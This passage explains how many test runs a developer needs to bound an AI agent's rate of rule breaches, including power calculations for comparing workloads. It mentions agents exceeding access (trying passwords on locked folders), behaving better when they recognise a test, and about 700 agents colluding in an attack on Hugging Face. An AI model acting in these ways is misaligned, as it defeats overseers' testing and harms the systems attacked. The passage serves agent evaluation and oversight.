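If n runs contain no breach, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs rule out only rates above about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Testing all five workloads to that level would take about 15,000 runs, or 120,000 hours of agent time if each run lasted eight hours.

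Even that may not be enough for a widely used agent. At 10,000 runs a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce ten breaches a day. To be confident of fewer than one a day on average, the developer would need about 30,000 runs of the relevant workload without a breach. If there were one breach, the developer would need about 47,000 runs.

Comparing workloads is even harder. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of runs under a full workload and 0.3% after finishing its task. The developer would need about 7,800 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer could get an earlier warning by also counting failed attempts, such as trying a password on a locked folder, which are probably more common than successful breaches.

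These calculations assume that the test runs resemble real use and don't influence one another. Three thousand runs with the same database are weak evidence of what the agent would do in a hospital, and an agent that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Agents that can communicate may also break rules together. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a developer could have tested each of them alone for thousands of runs without a violation and still not seen what they did once they found a message board.
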